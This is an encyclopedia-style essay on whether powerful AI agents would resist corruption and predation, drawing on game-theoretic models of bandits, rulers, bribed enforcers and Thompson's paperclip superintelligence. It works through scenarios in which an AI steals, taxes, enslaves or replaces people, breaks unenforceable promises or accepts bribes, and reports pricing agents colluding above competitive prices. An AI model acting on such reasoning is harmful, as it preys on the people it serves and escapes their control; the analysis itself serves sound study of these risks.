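# Whether powerful AI agents would be stable against corruption and predation

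## The claim and its terms

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that a sufficiently capable AI system would oppose corruption and predation even if nobody had built it to do so. They think that bribery, theft and extortion weaken any society or market where they are common, and that an intelligent agent that depends on such a society would recognise this and act to stop them. If these writers are right, people could count on some decent behaviour even from a system whose goals they had failed to shape. The idea draws on economics, political science and the study of evolution, and much of the evidence for and against it concerns people rather than AI systems.

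An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal, for instance by moving money or awarding contracts, as well as answering questions. A powerful agent is one, or a group acting as one, that other parties cannot easily punish or stop. Put together from the parts that different authors supply, the argument has five steps:

1. Systems that tolerate corruption or predation tend to fail.
2. A powerful agent would know this.
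3. It would want the system it belongs to to last.
4. Penalising offenders would be its best means to that end.
5. So it would penalise them.

Any of these steps can be false even if the ones before it are true. Step 1 is a claim about history, and it is false if corrupt systems commonly last as long as honest ones. The idea is old. Philp (1998) notes in *Corruption* that classical writers tied corruption to a collapse of civic virtue and the eventual destruction of the state, while modern theories focus more narrowly on the misuse of office.

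Step 2 could fail even though a powerful agent has presumably read whatever historians and economists have written, because the agent may learn little about its own case from a general pattern. For example, it might know that corrupt states often fall and still misjudge the one it is in. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that past data cannot show how people, institutions and other programs will respond to a system that has never operated among them.

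Step 3 depends on what the agent wants. An agent that will finish its task soon, or that can take its gains and start again elsewhere, may not need the system to last. Step 4 fails wherever something works better than punishment. For example, a customs office can reduce bribery by abolishing the permits its inspectors sell, and catching a thief sometimes costs more than the thief takes.

Finally, the conclusion covers only offences by others. Even strong reasons to stop other people from looting a treasury don't give an agent a reason not to loot it itself, yet the agent's own restraint is what people would most like to rely on.

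### Corruption and predation

Corruption is the use of entrusted authority for private gain, as when a customs inspector takes a bribe to waive a fine. This is close to the definition in Transparency International's *What is corruption?*, "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". No short definition covers every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* entry describes police officers who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice, and so corrupt the courts without gaining anything. For an AI agent, which may own nothing, "private gain" has to mean whatever serves its own goals, or its owner's, at the expense of those who gave it the authority.

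Predation is taking from a weaker party by force, fraud or threat, without its consent or fair payment. Armed men who stop a farmer on the road to market and take a third of the grain are predators. In *The Political Economy of Predation*, the economist Mehrdad Vahabi distinguishes predation, in which a dominant power hunts and the prey tries to get away, from war, in which both sides fight to win.

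Corruption and predation call for different remedies because only corruption requires that someone first granted authority. Whoever granted it can in principle take it back. A predator needs only to be stronger than its victim, so there is no authority to revoke.

### How self-interest can support cooperation, or its opposite

Most of the argument's terms come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no party can gain by abandoning alone. Driving on the right is an example, though driving on the left would work equally well. The economists Greif and Kingston point out that drivers keep to the right because they expect others to, and that the written rule only helps them settle on the same side.

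The public-goods game shows how an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Take four players with 10 coins each. Each either puts all 10 into a shared pool or keeps them. The pool doubles, and all four split it equally, whether they paid in or not. One player's result depends on the other three:

| Others who contribute | Coins if this player contributes | Coins if this player withholds |
|---|---|---|
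| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

Withholding earns a player 5 coins more in every row, so the only equilibrium in a single round is for everyone to withhold. Each player then ends with 10 coins instead of the 20 they could have had if all had paid. A player who withholds while others pay is a free rider.

Repeating the game can make contributing worthwhile. Suppose the four play every week without a known end, and each contributes until somebody withholds, then never contributes again. Whether this threat deters withholding depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. Contributing forever is worth 20/(1 − δ). Withholding brings 25 coins now and 10 in every later round, which is worth 25 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good whenever δ is 1/3 or more, so the players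 can keep the pool going if they are patient enough.

In that result, patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Everyone withholding remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, because no player gains by being the only one to contribute. Trivedi and colleagues make the same point about social systems in general, where several self-reinforcing patterns are usually possible and the danger is settling into a bad one.

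The arithmetic also leaves out effects on outsiders. The same threat of lost future income holds together a ring of crooked inspectors, for whom "contribute" means "share the bribes and keep quiet".

Punishment is another possible solution. If someone fines players more than 5 coins for withholding, contributing becomes the better choice even in a single round. But imposing the fine takes effort, and a player can contribute faithfully while leaving that work to others. Economists call such a player a second-order free rider.

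### Three meanings of "stable"

Corruption is often an equilibrium, though people who call it destabilising may mean that it is not one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes firms competing for government contracts where officials seriously consider only the firms that pay bribes. A firm that stops bribing loses the work, so even firms that dislike bribery keep doing it.

Biologists have a stricter notion of stability: resistance to invasion by a different strategy. John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* states the definition, a strategy qualifies if it does better against itself than any newcomer does against it. If a newcomer does equally well against it, the strategy still qualifies if it does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself.

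The standard illustration is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a prize worth V. Two Doves split the prize equally, while a Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of it. When two Hawks meet, they fight until one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that subtracts C from its payoff, so each averages (V − C)/2. A lone Hawk among Doves gets V per contest while the Doves get V/2 from each other, so Hawks spread.

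If the prize V is 4 and the harm from injury C is 2, each animal in a population of Hawks averages 1. A lone Dove among them gets 0, so Doves cannot return. A population of Doves would average 2, twice as much, but only the Hawk population resists invasion. If the harm outweighs the prize, say V = 2 and C = 4, the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, and the Hawks neither take over nor die out.

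Persistence, meaning how long a system actually lasts, is a separate matter. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin 2004) argues that self-enforcing equilibrium cannot by itself explain how an institution survives in a changing environment, or how the processes it sets off lead to its end. For example, a bribery ring might be a perfect equilibrium for twenty years while it drains the treasury that pays for the contracts.

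A system can be poor and cruel and still pass all three tests. In a ministry where every official sells permits, for example, no official might gain by refusing alone, honest recruits might lose promotions to colleagues who buy them, and the practice might last for generations. Step 1 of the argument requires corrupt systems to fail the test of persistence, and evidence that they perform badly or treat people unjustly does not show that they do.

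### Hall, "superwisdom" and the standard reply

J. Storrs Hall gives the fullest optimistic version of the claim in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. He starts from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs, in which a program called tit-for-tat did well by cooperating with others that cooperated. Hall concludes that where agents can recognise one another, cooperators do well and cooperation can become an evolutionarily stable strategy. On his account, cheating helps an agent only in the very short term. An AI has no natural lifespan, so it would plan far ahead (its discount factor, δ, would be close to 1) and would have to keep any misdeed hidden for ever. It could also keep track of many more partners than a person can.

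Hall cites World Bank figures from 2006 as evidence that honesty is advantageous. Wealth per head was $7,532 in low-income countries and $439,063 in high-income ones, and most of the difference lay in education and in institutions such as the rule of law. The figures show a gap in performance, but they do not show that lawless countries collapse sooner. Some of the causation may also run the other way, since rich countries can afford better courts.

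Hall also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a highly productive party still gains by trading with a less productive one. In his example, a skilled worker gives a slower neighbour, Joe, twelve widgets for eight "doohickeys" and saves half an hour. The example assumes that the worker trades for the doohickeys rather than seizing them. Making them would take the worker two hours, so seizing them saves two hours, four times the gain from trade, before counting the effort of using force and the effects of whatever Joe does afterwards. When one side is much stronger, Hall's argument depends on whether these are large enough to make trade the better choice.

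Hall concedes that AI systems may differ in ability far more than people do, and that this could cancel the evolutionary pressure to return favours. He also calls slavery "a stable form of social organization" over many centuries, which is hard to reconcile with step 1.

*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, a 2010 blog post by Lincoln Cannon, gives a more hesitant version of the claim. Cannon doubts that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could last if it destroyed the surroundings its own goals depended on. He was answering a talk by Joshua Fox, who had argued that self-interest produces good conduct only when other parties can monitor, punish and reward, and that people may be unable to do this with a superintelligence. Cannon agreed that nobody should rely on benevolence emerging unaided. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky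 and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Fox's objection: once nobody can punish a superintelligence for breaking its promises, it has no practical reason to keep them. In the public-goods game, this is like removing both the fine and the threat to stop contributing, so that the only incentive left is the 5 coins gained by withholding.

In *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a post written with the language model Claude Sonnet 4, the inventor Max Abecassis (2025) makes a bolder argument that doesn't depend on repeated play or reputation. Abecassis argues that a system that improves itself must be able to tell better from worse, and that it cannot limit this ability to engineering. It will also judge its own goals and drop destructive ones as incoherent. Competition would then favour such wise systems, which would "identify, outmaneuver, and neutralize" cruder rivals.

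The weak point in *The Superwisdom Thesis* is the step from recognising value to caring about it. Its main examples of objective value are geometrical, such as the hexagonal cells of a honeycomb, which enclose the most space with the least wall. Someone can recognise the value of that design and still destroy the honeycomb to take the honey. One reader replied that cooperation works among people because they are about equally effective, and that for an AI able to copy itself and build its own robots, cooperation would have more drawbacks than benefits.

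The standard reply to all such arguments is the orthogonality thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that intelligence and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent could have any degree of this skill and want only to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to fully understand them. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

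This objection applies directly to Abecassis. The five-step argument is harder to dismiss because it assumes only that the agent is self-interested. An agent that wants digits of pi needs electricity, and might well guard the power stations against thieves. Bostrom answers that such cooperation lasts only while circumstances reward it. Once the agent expects to get more digits by destroying humanity than by working with it, it immediately stops cooperating.

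Not everyone accepts the thesis for present-day systems. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because the texts they learn from rarely contain plans to steal or embezzle and often condemn such acts. That would give a model a reason to oppose corruption, but the reason would come from its training rather than from the instability of corrupt systems. Heylighen also holds that these models have no drive to preserve themselves or compete for resources. If so, they are not the self-interested agents that the five steps describe. Others also disagree about what motives AI systems have, and step 3 depends on the answer.

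### Four roles for an AI agent

"Stable against corruption" can describe several situations, depending on the AI agent's role. For example, a port authority might give an agent the job of clearing cargo.

The agent may be a victim, as when an importer deceives it with forged papers. The outcome then depends mostly on how well it resists manipulation, and its good intentions help little.

An AI agent may itself be corrupt, for example by waiving duties for importers who do its owner favours. Experiments can test this directly by tempting an agent. In a related case, Trivedi and colleagues report that pricing agents built on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. This overcharging is a borderline case of predation because the buyers consent, but it shows agents sustaining a pattern that profits them at others' expense.

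In step 5, the agent is an enforcer that audits the human inspectors and fines the dishonest ones. This role raises two separate questions: whether the agent will punish even when doing so harms it, and whether someone can bribe or mislead it. Frequent punishment is weak evidence that enforcement is working. IAI's *The paradox of corruption* describes anticorruption drives, including arrests and executions, that serve to purge enemies and prop up oppressive systems.

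Or the agent may be the ruler of the port, who sets the duties and whom nobody can remove. No experiment can safely put an AI system in that position, so the evidence has to come from mathematical models and from human autocrats. The optimists' argument for this case does not depend on anyone being able to punish the agent. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that a superintelligence intent on acquiring resources would not take everything if it had a lasting stake in what people produce, much as a "stationary bandit", a robber who settles among his victims, leaves them enough to keep working.

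## Models of a strong party that can take from a weak one

Thompson borrows the stationary bandit from the economist Mancur Olson, who recalls in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that the idea came to him by chance while he was reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China and taxed it heavily for their own profit. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and defeated the large roving army of a bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on.

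Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect again next year, so he does better by taking a regular part of the harvest and leaving people a reason to plant. He also gains by forbidding the murder of his taxpayers and by paying for public goods that raise output. Olson calls this stake in the output of the whole territory an "encompassing interest". He compares the settled bandit to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, rather than to a wolf that hunts elk. The settled bandit is still a predator in the sense defined earlier.

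The ruler shows this restraint only if he expects to stay in power long enough to gain from it. Suppose a mill is worth 100 coins and yields 10 coins a year in tax. A ruler who expects five more years in power would collect 50 coins by taxing it but 100 by seizing it. Olson adds that such a ruler gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. A promise to leave the mill alone is not very credible, because no court can hold an absolute ruler to it. Olson found no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property.

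Olson's theory gives little support to step 1, the claim that predatory systems tend to fail. He expects autocracies to perform well for a generation at most, but he observes that determined autocrats, from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein, have survived while inflicting terrible suffering. Each subject who rebels bears the full risk and receives a tiny share of the benefit, so most people leave rebellion to others. Autocrats usually fall for other reasons, such as a disputed succession, and often another autocrat takes over. An AI agent that does not age might never face a succession.

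Researchers have since tested the theory on armed groups in eastern Congo, but simple arithmetic is enough to show how much restraint it implies.

### How much a ruler would take

Olson and Martin McGuire turned the argument into a mathematical model in 1996. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate its central conditions. The ruler chooses a tax rate and a level of spending on public goods to maximize the revenue left after paying for those goods. Taxes discourage work, so beyond some point a higher rate brings in less money.

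Suppose a country produces 100(1 − t) coins, where t is the tax rate, so output falls from 100 coins with no tax to zero when the ruler takes everything. His revenue is 100t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 50%. Output is then 50 coins, and the ruler and his subjects get 25 each. At 60% he would collect only 24. So even a ruler with no sympathy for his subjects stops at half, but they end up with a quarter of what they would have had with no tax. If heavy taxes discouraged work less than this example assumes, his best rate would be higher.

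A ruler who also earns money in the economy has a reason to take less, because taxes shrink his own earnings. This is how Olson explains why an elected majority redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does. Let F be the ruler's share of the income left after tax. His total income is 100(1 − t)[t + F(1 − t)], which is highest when

t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F)).

| Ruler's share of after-tax income, F | Tax rate | Output | Ruler's total income | Everyone else's income |
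|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A ruler who earns half of all income stops taxing for his own benefit, though in the full model he would still collect enough tax to pay for public goods.

Whether an AI agent has reason to hold back from taking depends less on how rich it is than on where its wealth comes from. If it owns shops that sell to people, taxing those people hurts its own sales. But if it owns automated mines that supply only its own factories, it can be very rich and still lose nothing when people stop working, so its F, the term that restrains a ruler, is zero.

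The model leaves out most of what makes real rulers insecure. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, notes that in this kind of model the king holds power indefinitely and spends nothing to keep it. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, points out that the 1996 model has no time periods, so its mathematics never included Olson's claim that patient rulers take less. Skaperdas finds a formal version of that claim in an earlier model by Grossman and Noh, in which a ruler who overtaxes provokes a revolt and shortens his reign. The threat of revolt would not restrain an AI agent that nobody could overthrow.

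### Thompson's four settings

Thompson's model does include time. In it, a superintelligent AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI needs zinc, which it can buy from the people who own it or steal from them. Thompson places this AI in four settings that differ in what people can do about theft.

In the mildest setting, governments can still punish the AI. The AI does better by stealing than by buying unless it is punished, in which case it does worse. People will punish a theft only if doing so costs them less than the theft did. If a theft costs them 10 coins and recovering the zinc would cost 15, they won't act, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Thompson accepts the implication that people may rationally tolerate some theft by AI systems, as societies tolerate some crime.

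Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs control neighbouring regions. If the local AI steals everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can prevent this by "skimming", or taking little enough that people stay. Having rivals nearby protects people only if at least one of them would take less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If the AIs formed a coalition, people would have nowhere better to go.

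A single dominant AI, from which nobody can flee, is the case closest to Olson's. It can seize everything at once or collect a regular tax. Let S be what it gets in the period when it seizes everything. Let s be what it gets in each later period, when people have lost their tools and their reason to work. Let T be the tax it could collect in every period. With a discount factor of δ, taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), while seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, or

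δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10. Taxing is then worth at least as much as seizing if the AI's discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 400 and seizing at 190, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.5, it values taxing at 80 and seizing at 110, so it seizes. Thompson assumes that buying the zinc earns the AI less than taxing in every period, so it never buys.

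Thompson calls taxing a kind of theft, and says that the same reasoning applies if the AI enslaves people. The AI would feed, heal and educate its slaves to the extent that this raised the long-run value of what they produced.

If a period is a year, the 0.67 threshold is not demanding, since it means valuing 100 coins next year at only 67 today. Thompson, like Hall, expects an AI to be far more patient than that, and adds that it can keep backup copies of itself. But a discount factor also has to allow for the chance of losing power. An AI that cares about next year exactly as much as this year, but sees a 40% chance each year that a rival or its own developers will displace it, has an effective discount factor of 0.6. That is below the threshold, so it seizes. Backups do not help, because a copy without control of the territory collects no tax. An AI that expected to hold power only briefly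 would be in the same position as Olson's insecure kings.

Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own powers, for example by fixing a tax schedule or capping its share, so that people would invest more. Olson's doubt about royal promises applies here, since nobody could enforce these limits. Leeson (2007), in *Anarchy, Monopoly, and Predation*, similarly argues that the monopoly owner of a private community maximises profit by extorting money from tenants in breach of their contracts. The prospect of repeated dealings may not prevent this when one side is physically stronger.

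In Thompson's last setting the AI has only one chance to take from people, so future taxes cannot restrain it. His solution comes from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which uses reports by about 20 European travellers in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland from the Angolan coast to get ivory, beeswax and rubber from villages that had few guns. The villagers could not run away, so refusing to deal with a caravan that had robbed them would not stop it from robbing them again.

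The villagers kept very little in store. They left the rubber in the forest until someone had paid for it, and they asked for payment in goods they used up quickly, such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco. A caravan that came to steal therefore found almost nothing. Caravans could get rubber by paying in advance and waiting, sometimes for years. Because the villagers then owed it rubber, a caravan also had a reason to keep them alive and protect them from other caravans.

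Thompson's AI faces the same choice. It pays in advance if the later delivery, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people and doing something else. If the delivery is worth 50 coins on arrival and ignoring people is worth 30, the AI pays as long as its discount factor for the wait is at least 30/50, or 0.6. In the model, people get higher payoffs than under the monopolist because the AI buys from them.

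The method failed for Angolan villages whose wealth was in slaves and livestock, which they could not leave in the forest. Leeson finds few mentions of credit from traders to villages in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major export, and many in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had replaced them. Villages that could not hide their wealth demanded tribute before trading. Patient caravans paid it, which helped make up for what the villages lost to impatient caravans that attacked.

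People facing a powerful AI could withhold work they had not yet done, as the villagers did with rubber. They could not withhold land, mines or power stations, which already exist and could be seized. In Thompson's one-shot model, the AI also cannot force people to work, though an AI that strong presumably could. If so, people's threat to produce only what they need for themselves would lose most of its effect.

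### When people are replaceable

The monopolist's restraint depends heavily on s, the amount the AI would get in each period after seizing everything. Thompson assumes s is less than the tax, because the AI needs willing human producers. The table varies only s, with S fixed at 100 and T at 40. In every row, taxing is worth 400 to an AI with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Later income after seizing, s | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes | Value of seizing at a discount factor of 0.9 |
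|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 190 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 370 |
| 39 | 0.98 | 451 |
| 45 | 1.09 (impossible) | 505 |

In the last row, machines work the seized land and mines without any people and yield 45 a period, more than people would have paid in tax. The threshold is above 1, which no discount factor can reach, so the AI does better by seizing however patient it is.

Patience can even make an AI more likely to replace people. Suppose that building the machines costs 70, so the AI nets only 30 in the period when it seizes everything, then gets 45 in each later period. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 values this plan at 75 and taxing at 80, so it keeps taxing. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values the plan at 435 and taxing at 400, so it replaces people. The more patient AI accepts the lower initial income because it gives more weight to the later gains, whereas Hall expected planning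 far ahead to make an AI behave better.

At present s is low, since AI systems depend on people to make chips and keep power grids running. The model therefore implies that people are better protected now than they will be once machines can do that work.

Thompson replies in a footnote with comparative advantage, which Hall also used. Even if the AI could produce zinc more efficiently than people can, its computing power might be worth more designing nanomachines. It would then leave the zinc to people and tax them. This reply holds as long as the AI's own computing power is the scarce resource, but it fails if the AI can easily build a simple machine to do the mining.

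The reply also fails if people use up things that the AI wants. Suppose the land and electricity that support a mining town yield the AI 40 coins a period in tax, but would yield 45 if used to run machines. The AI gains by clearing the town, even if mining is what the townspeople do best. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by dividing work when each keeps its own resources, but it does not guarantee that the weaker party produces enough for the stronger one to benefit from keeping it alive.

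In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that if its projects harmed people as a side effect, they might pay it to do less harm. But an AI with no use for human labour may still want the land under a city. People would also have to pay it with something it valued and could not take.

### Models in which predation is the equilibrium

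Step 1 assumes that a system built on taking is unstable. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy in which taking is the only way to get anything, and proves that it has an equilibrium. Each person has a known rank in strength, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one and loses nothing by doing so. A "jungle equilibrium" is a division of goods in which nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or held by a weaker person.

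In one of their examples, Ada is stronger than Ben, and Ben is stronger than Cy. Ada and Ben both like the lake house best, and Ben's second choice is the farmhouse. Ada takes the lake house, Ben takes the farmhouse, and Cy gets the hut that nobody else wanted. Ben would prefer the lake house but cannot evict Ada, and Ada doesn't want to move. The outcome is also efficient in the economist's sense, because no rearrangement could make one of them better off without making another worse off.

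Economists often praise competitive markets for this kind of efficiency. Piccione and Rubinstein wanted partly to expose the rhetoric in this praise, because an economy run entirely by force can be efficient in the same way. They also show that if the three had to buy the houses with gold, and Ada had the most and Cy the least, each would get the same house as they would by force.

Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle leaves out production, so fear of robbery cannot make anyone work less. It also assumes that each person can consume only so much. They point out that without that limit, the strongest would take everything. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has no such limit, so the jungle would be far worse for the people ranked below it than the housing example suggests.

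In Skaperdas's model, people choose to be producers or bandits, and producers spend half their time guarding what they make. With no ruler, a population of 100 settles at 50 producers and 50 bandits. The producers make 25 units in all, and each person ends up with a quarter of a unit. A ruler then hires 20 people as guards and ends banditry. The other 80 people produce 40 units, but the ruler keeps the extra 15, and everyone else still gets a quarter of a unit. If the ruler is better at extracting goods than the bandits were, each producer's share can fall to about 0.15 of a unit, which leaves producers worse off than they were with the bandits.

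Competition between rulers does not help the producers in this model. Thompson's rival AIs compete by taking less, whereas Skaperdas's rulers fight over territory, and in the long run the fighting uses up all the gains from order. Skaperdas nevertheless finds rule by competing warlords more stable than self-government, because self-governing groups have to stay small to prevent free riding and then struggle to survive next to warlords. Whether several powerful AIs would be better for people than one depends on how they would compete.

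Economists have reached different conclusions about whether a selfish ruler is better than none. Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, find that a state whose rulers tax for their own ends can leave both output and popular welfare lower than anarchy or organised banditry would. Such a state may still provide public goods like protection, but it chooses the ones that raise revenue, and people can end up worse off once it changes taxes in response. Grossman, in *Make us a king*, finds that if robbery is effective enough, everyone is better off with a king, including would-be robbers, even though the king serves only a ruling elite. These results are compatible, because how a selfish ruler compares with anarchy depends partly on how bad anarchy is.

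A predatory government can also displace a better one without fighting it. In Azfar and McGuire's model, an autocrat and a perfectly democratic government tax the same people. The autocrat has already set taxes so high that any further tax, even one spent entirely on public goods, would do the citizens more harm than good. The democratic government would like to lower the total tax but cannot, so it stops taxing and spending to spare the citizens further harm. This result runs against Abecassis's expectation that competition would favour wise and cooperative systems over cruder rivals.

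### What such a ruler would punish

Olson's theory gives Step 5 some support, since Feng did suppress bandits. A settled ruler loses revenue when other people rob his taxpayers, so he has a reason to stop them. In the same model, though, a ruler who takes half of all output receives only half of any increase in it, so he will spend a coin on policing only if it adds at least two coins to output. If a patrol costs 10 coins and would raise output by 15, the country as a whole would gain 5 coins, but the ruler would get back only 7.5 of the 10 he spent, so he does not send it.

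The ruler is just as selective about which corruption he stops. If an official embezzles 10 coins from the treasury, the ruler loses 10. If an inspector extorts 10 coins from merchants and their output falls by 4 as a result, the ruler loses 2. He would punish the embezzler first, and would spend no more than 2 coins to stop the inspector. If the inspector gives the ruler half of the extorted money, the ruler comes out 3 coins ahead and has no reason to stop the extortion.

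These models predict that a strong party that needs the weak and expects to stay in power will limit how much it takes, and will drive out competing thieves when it gains from doing so. In the models, it has no reason to stop taking altogether or to punish corruption that benefits it.

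## Models of punishment when the punisher can be bribed

Olson's ruler punishes thieves for his own benefit. Most enforcers, such as judges and customs auditors, act for somebody else, and an offender can bribe them with part of the proceeds. An AI agent that audited inspectors for a port authority could be offered the same kind of bribe. Whether its punishments protected the port would depend on what kept the agent from accepting.

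### Why punishing is a public good

In the public-goods game described earlier, four players sustained the pool by threatening never to contribute again once anyone withheld. Carrying out that threat also hurts the players who did nothing wrong. In a group of a thousand, a single lapse would end cooperation for everybody. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) reports that models of repeated play predict cooperation will rarely evolve in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives. A fine does less damage because only the offender pays it.

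Somebody still has to impose the fine. Suppose imposing it costs the punisher 1 coin and makes a withholder contribute 10 coins that round. In the four-player game, where the pool doubles, the contribution returns 5 coins to each player, so even a selfish player would pay the 1 coin if nobody else did. In a group of 100 with the same doubling, it returns only 0.2 of a coin to each player. The group still gains overall, but the punisher loses 0.8 of a coin.

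Punishing is then itself a public good, and second-order free riders, who contribute but never punish, earn slightly more than punishers. If people copy whoever earns most, punishers become rarer until withholding contributions is profitable again. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but doing so also reduces the punisher's earnings, so the same problem recurs at each further level of punishment. Some theorists assume that a state does the punishing, which doesn't explain how people cooperated before states existed. Others assume that punishers lose nothing by punishing, or accept the endless chain of punishment, which Henrich and Boyd say "seems like a mathematical trick".

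Henrich and Boyd instead rely on conformity to sustain punishment. When nearly everyone contributes and punishes, there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers lose very little, and a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs that loss. Suppose 1 in 100 would-be contributors lapses by mistake, and each fine costs the offender 4 coins and the punisher 1. By their formula, copying the majority needs only about 0.25% of the weight in people's choices to sustain punishment, with the rest going to copying whoever earns most. Without punishment, copying the majority would need more than half the weight to keep people contributing.

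This mechanism can enforce bad rules as well as good ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made that point in 1992 in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In their model, people punish rule-breakers and anyone who fails to punish rule-breakers.

In a hypothetical village, custom requires everyone to throw 5 coins into the sea each year. Anyone who refuses is fined 8 coins. Helping to collect a fine takes effort worth 1 coin, and anyone who won't help is also fined 8 coins. Nobody gains by giving up the custom alone, although everyone would be 5 coins richer each year if the whole village gave it up. The custom also takes little effort to maintain, because there are no fines to collect as long as everyone obeys. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) likewise shows that norms can be stable even when they make both the individual and the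 group worse off.

A police force that shares out its bribes can last if officers punish any colleague who refuses a share. So even a powerful agent that reliably punished people for breaking the rules might be sustaining a corrupt system.

### What a bribe changes

In a variant of the earlier four-player game, one player is the enforcer. A member who withholds gains 5 coins, so a fine of 8 coins is enough to deter withholding.

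Now suppose the enforcer will cut the fine to 2 coins in return for a bribe of 1. Withholding gains the member 5 coins and costs it 3, so withholding is profitable again. The enforcer gains the 1-coin bribe but loses the 5 coins that the member's contribution would have returned to it. Accepting the bribe would leave the enforcer 4 coins worse off, so it should refuse.

The enforcer has a reason to refuse a bribe only if it looks ahead. Once the member has withheld, the 5 coins are gone, and the enforcer chooses between a bribe of 1 and nothing. Suppose that accepting leads the member to withhold and bribe in every later round, while refusing leads the member to contribute. With a discount factor of δ, accepting is worth 1 − 4δ/(1 − δ) relative to refusing. This is negative whenever δ is above 0.2, so an enforcer needs very little patience to refuse.

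The result depends on the enforcer's large share of the pool. Suppose there are 20 players and the pool still doubles, so that each coin returns only 0.1 to each player. A member now gains 9 by withholding, and the enforcer loses just 1. If the normal fine is 12, a member will pay a bribe of 3 to avoid it, and the enforcer gains 2 overall. If all 19 members do this, the enforcer gains 38 coins a round compared with full cooperation, and each member ends the round with 8 coins instead of 20. Even a patient enforcer would take the bribes, because it profits from them in every round.

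This is Olson's encompassing interest on a smaller scale. An enforcer with no share in the pool loses nothing by taking bribes, however far ahead it looks. An AI agent auditing a port is in that position unless its designers give it goals that depend on importers paying their duties. The agent might not act on this calculation, and researchers have since had both people and AI agents play bribery games to see what they do.

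### Enforcers whom people can avoid

An enforcer without a share in the pool may still have customers to lose. Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019), in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, built a model around this possibility. Two players meet, and each can give up 0.5 to provide the other with 1. Each first pays an umpire a fee of 0.2. An honest umpire fines a player who gives nothing, while a corrupt umpire takes a bribe instead. In one set of their simulations the fine was 2 and the bribe 0.2, which produces these payoffs for a player whose partner gives:

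| Umpire | Payoff from giving | Payoff from not giving |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Corrupt | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A player can spend another 0.1 to find out which kind of umpire is on duty and opt out. Players and umpires tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally try a random strategy.

When umpires are honest, checking them lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 a game for no benefit, so players stop checking. Corrupt umpires then earn as much as honest ones while everybody cooperates, and more whenever a cheat offers a bribe. Corrupt umpires become more common, then cheating does, and checking becomes worthwhile. If every umpire is corrupt, the players settle at 75% who check and would cooperate, and 25% who cheat without checking. An honest umpire would then earn 0.4 a game, while the corrupt ones average 0.05 because in most games at least one player has checked and left. Honest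 umpires take over, players stop checking, and the cycle repeats.

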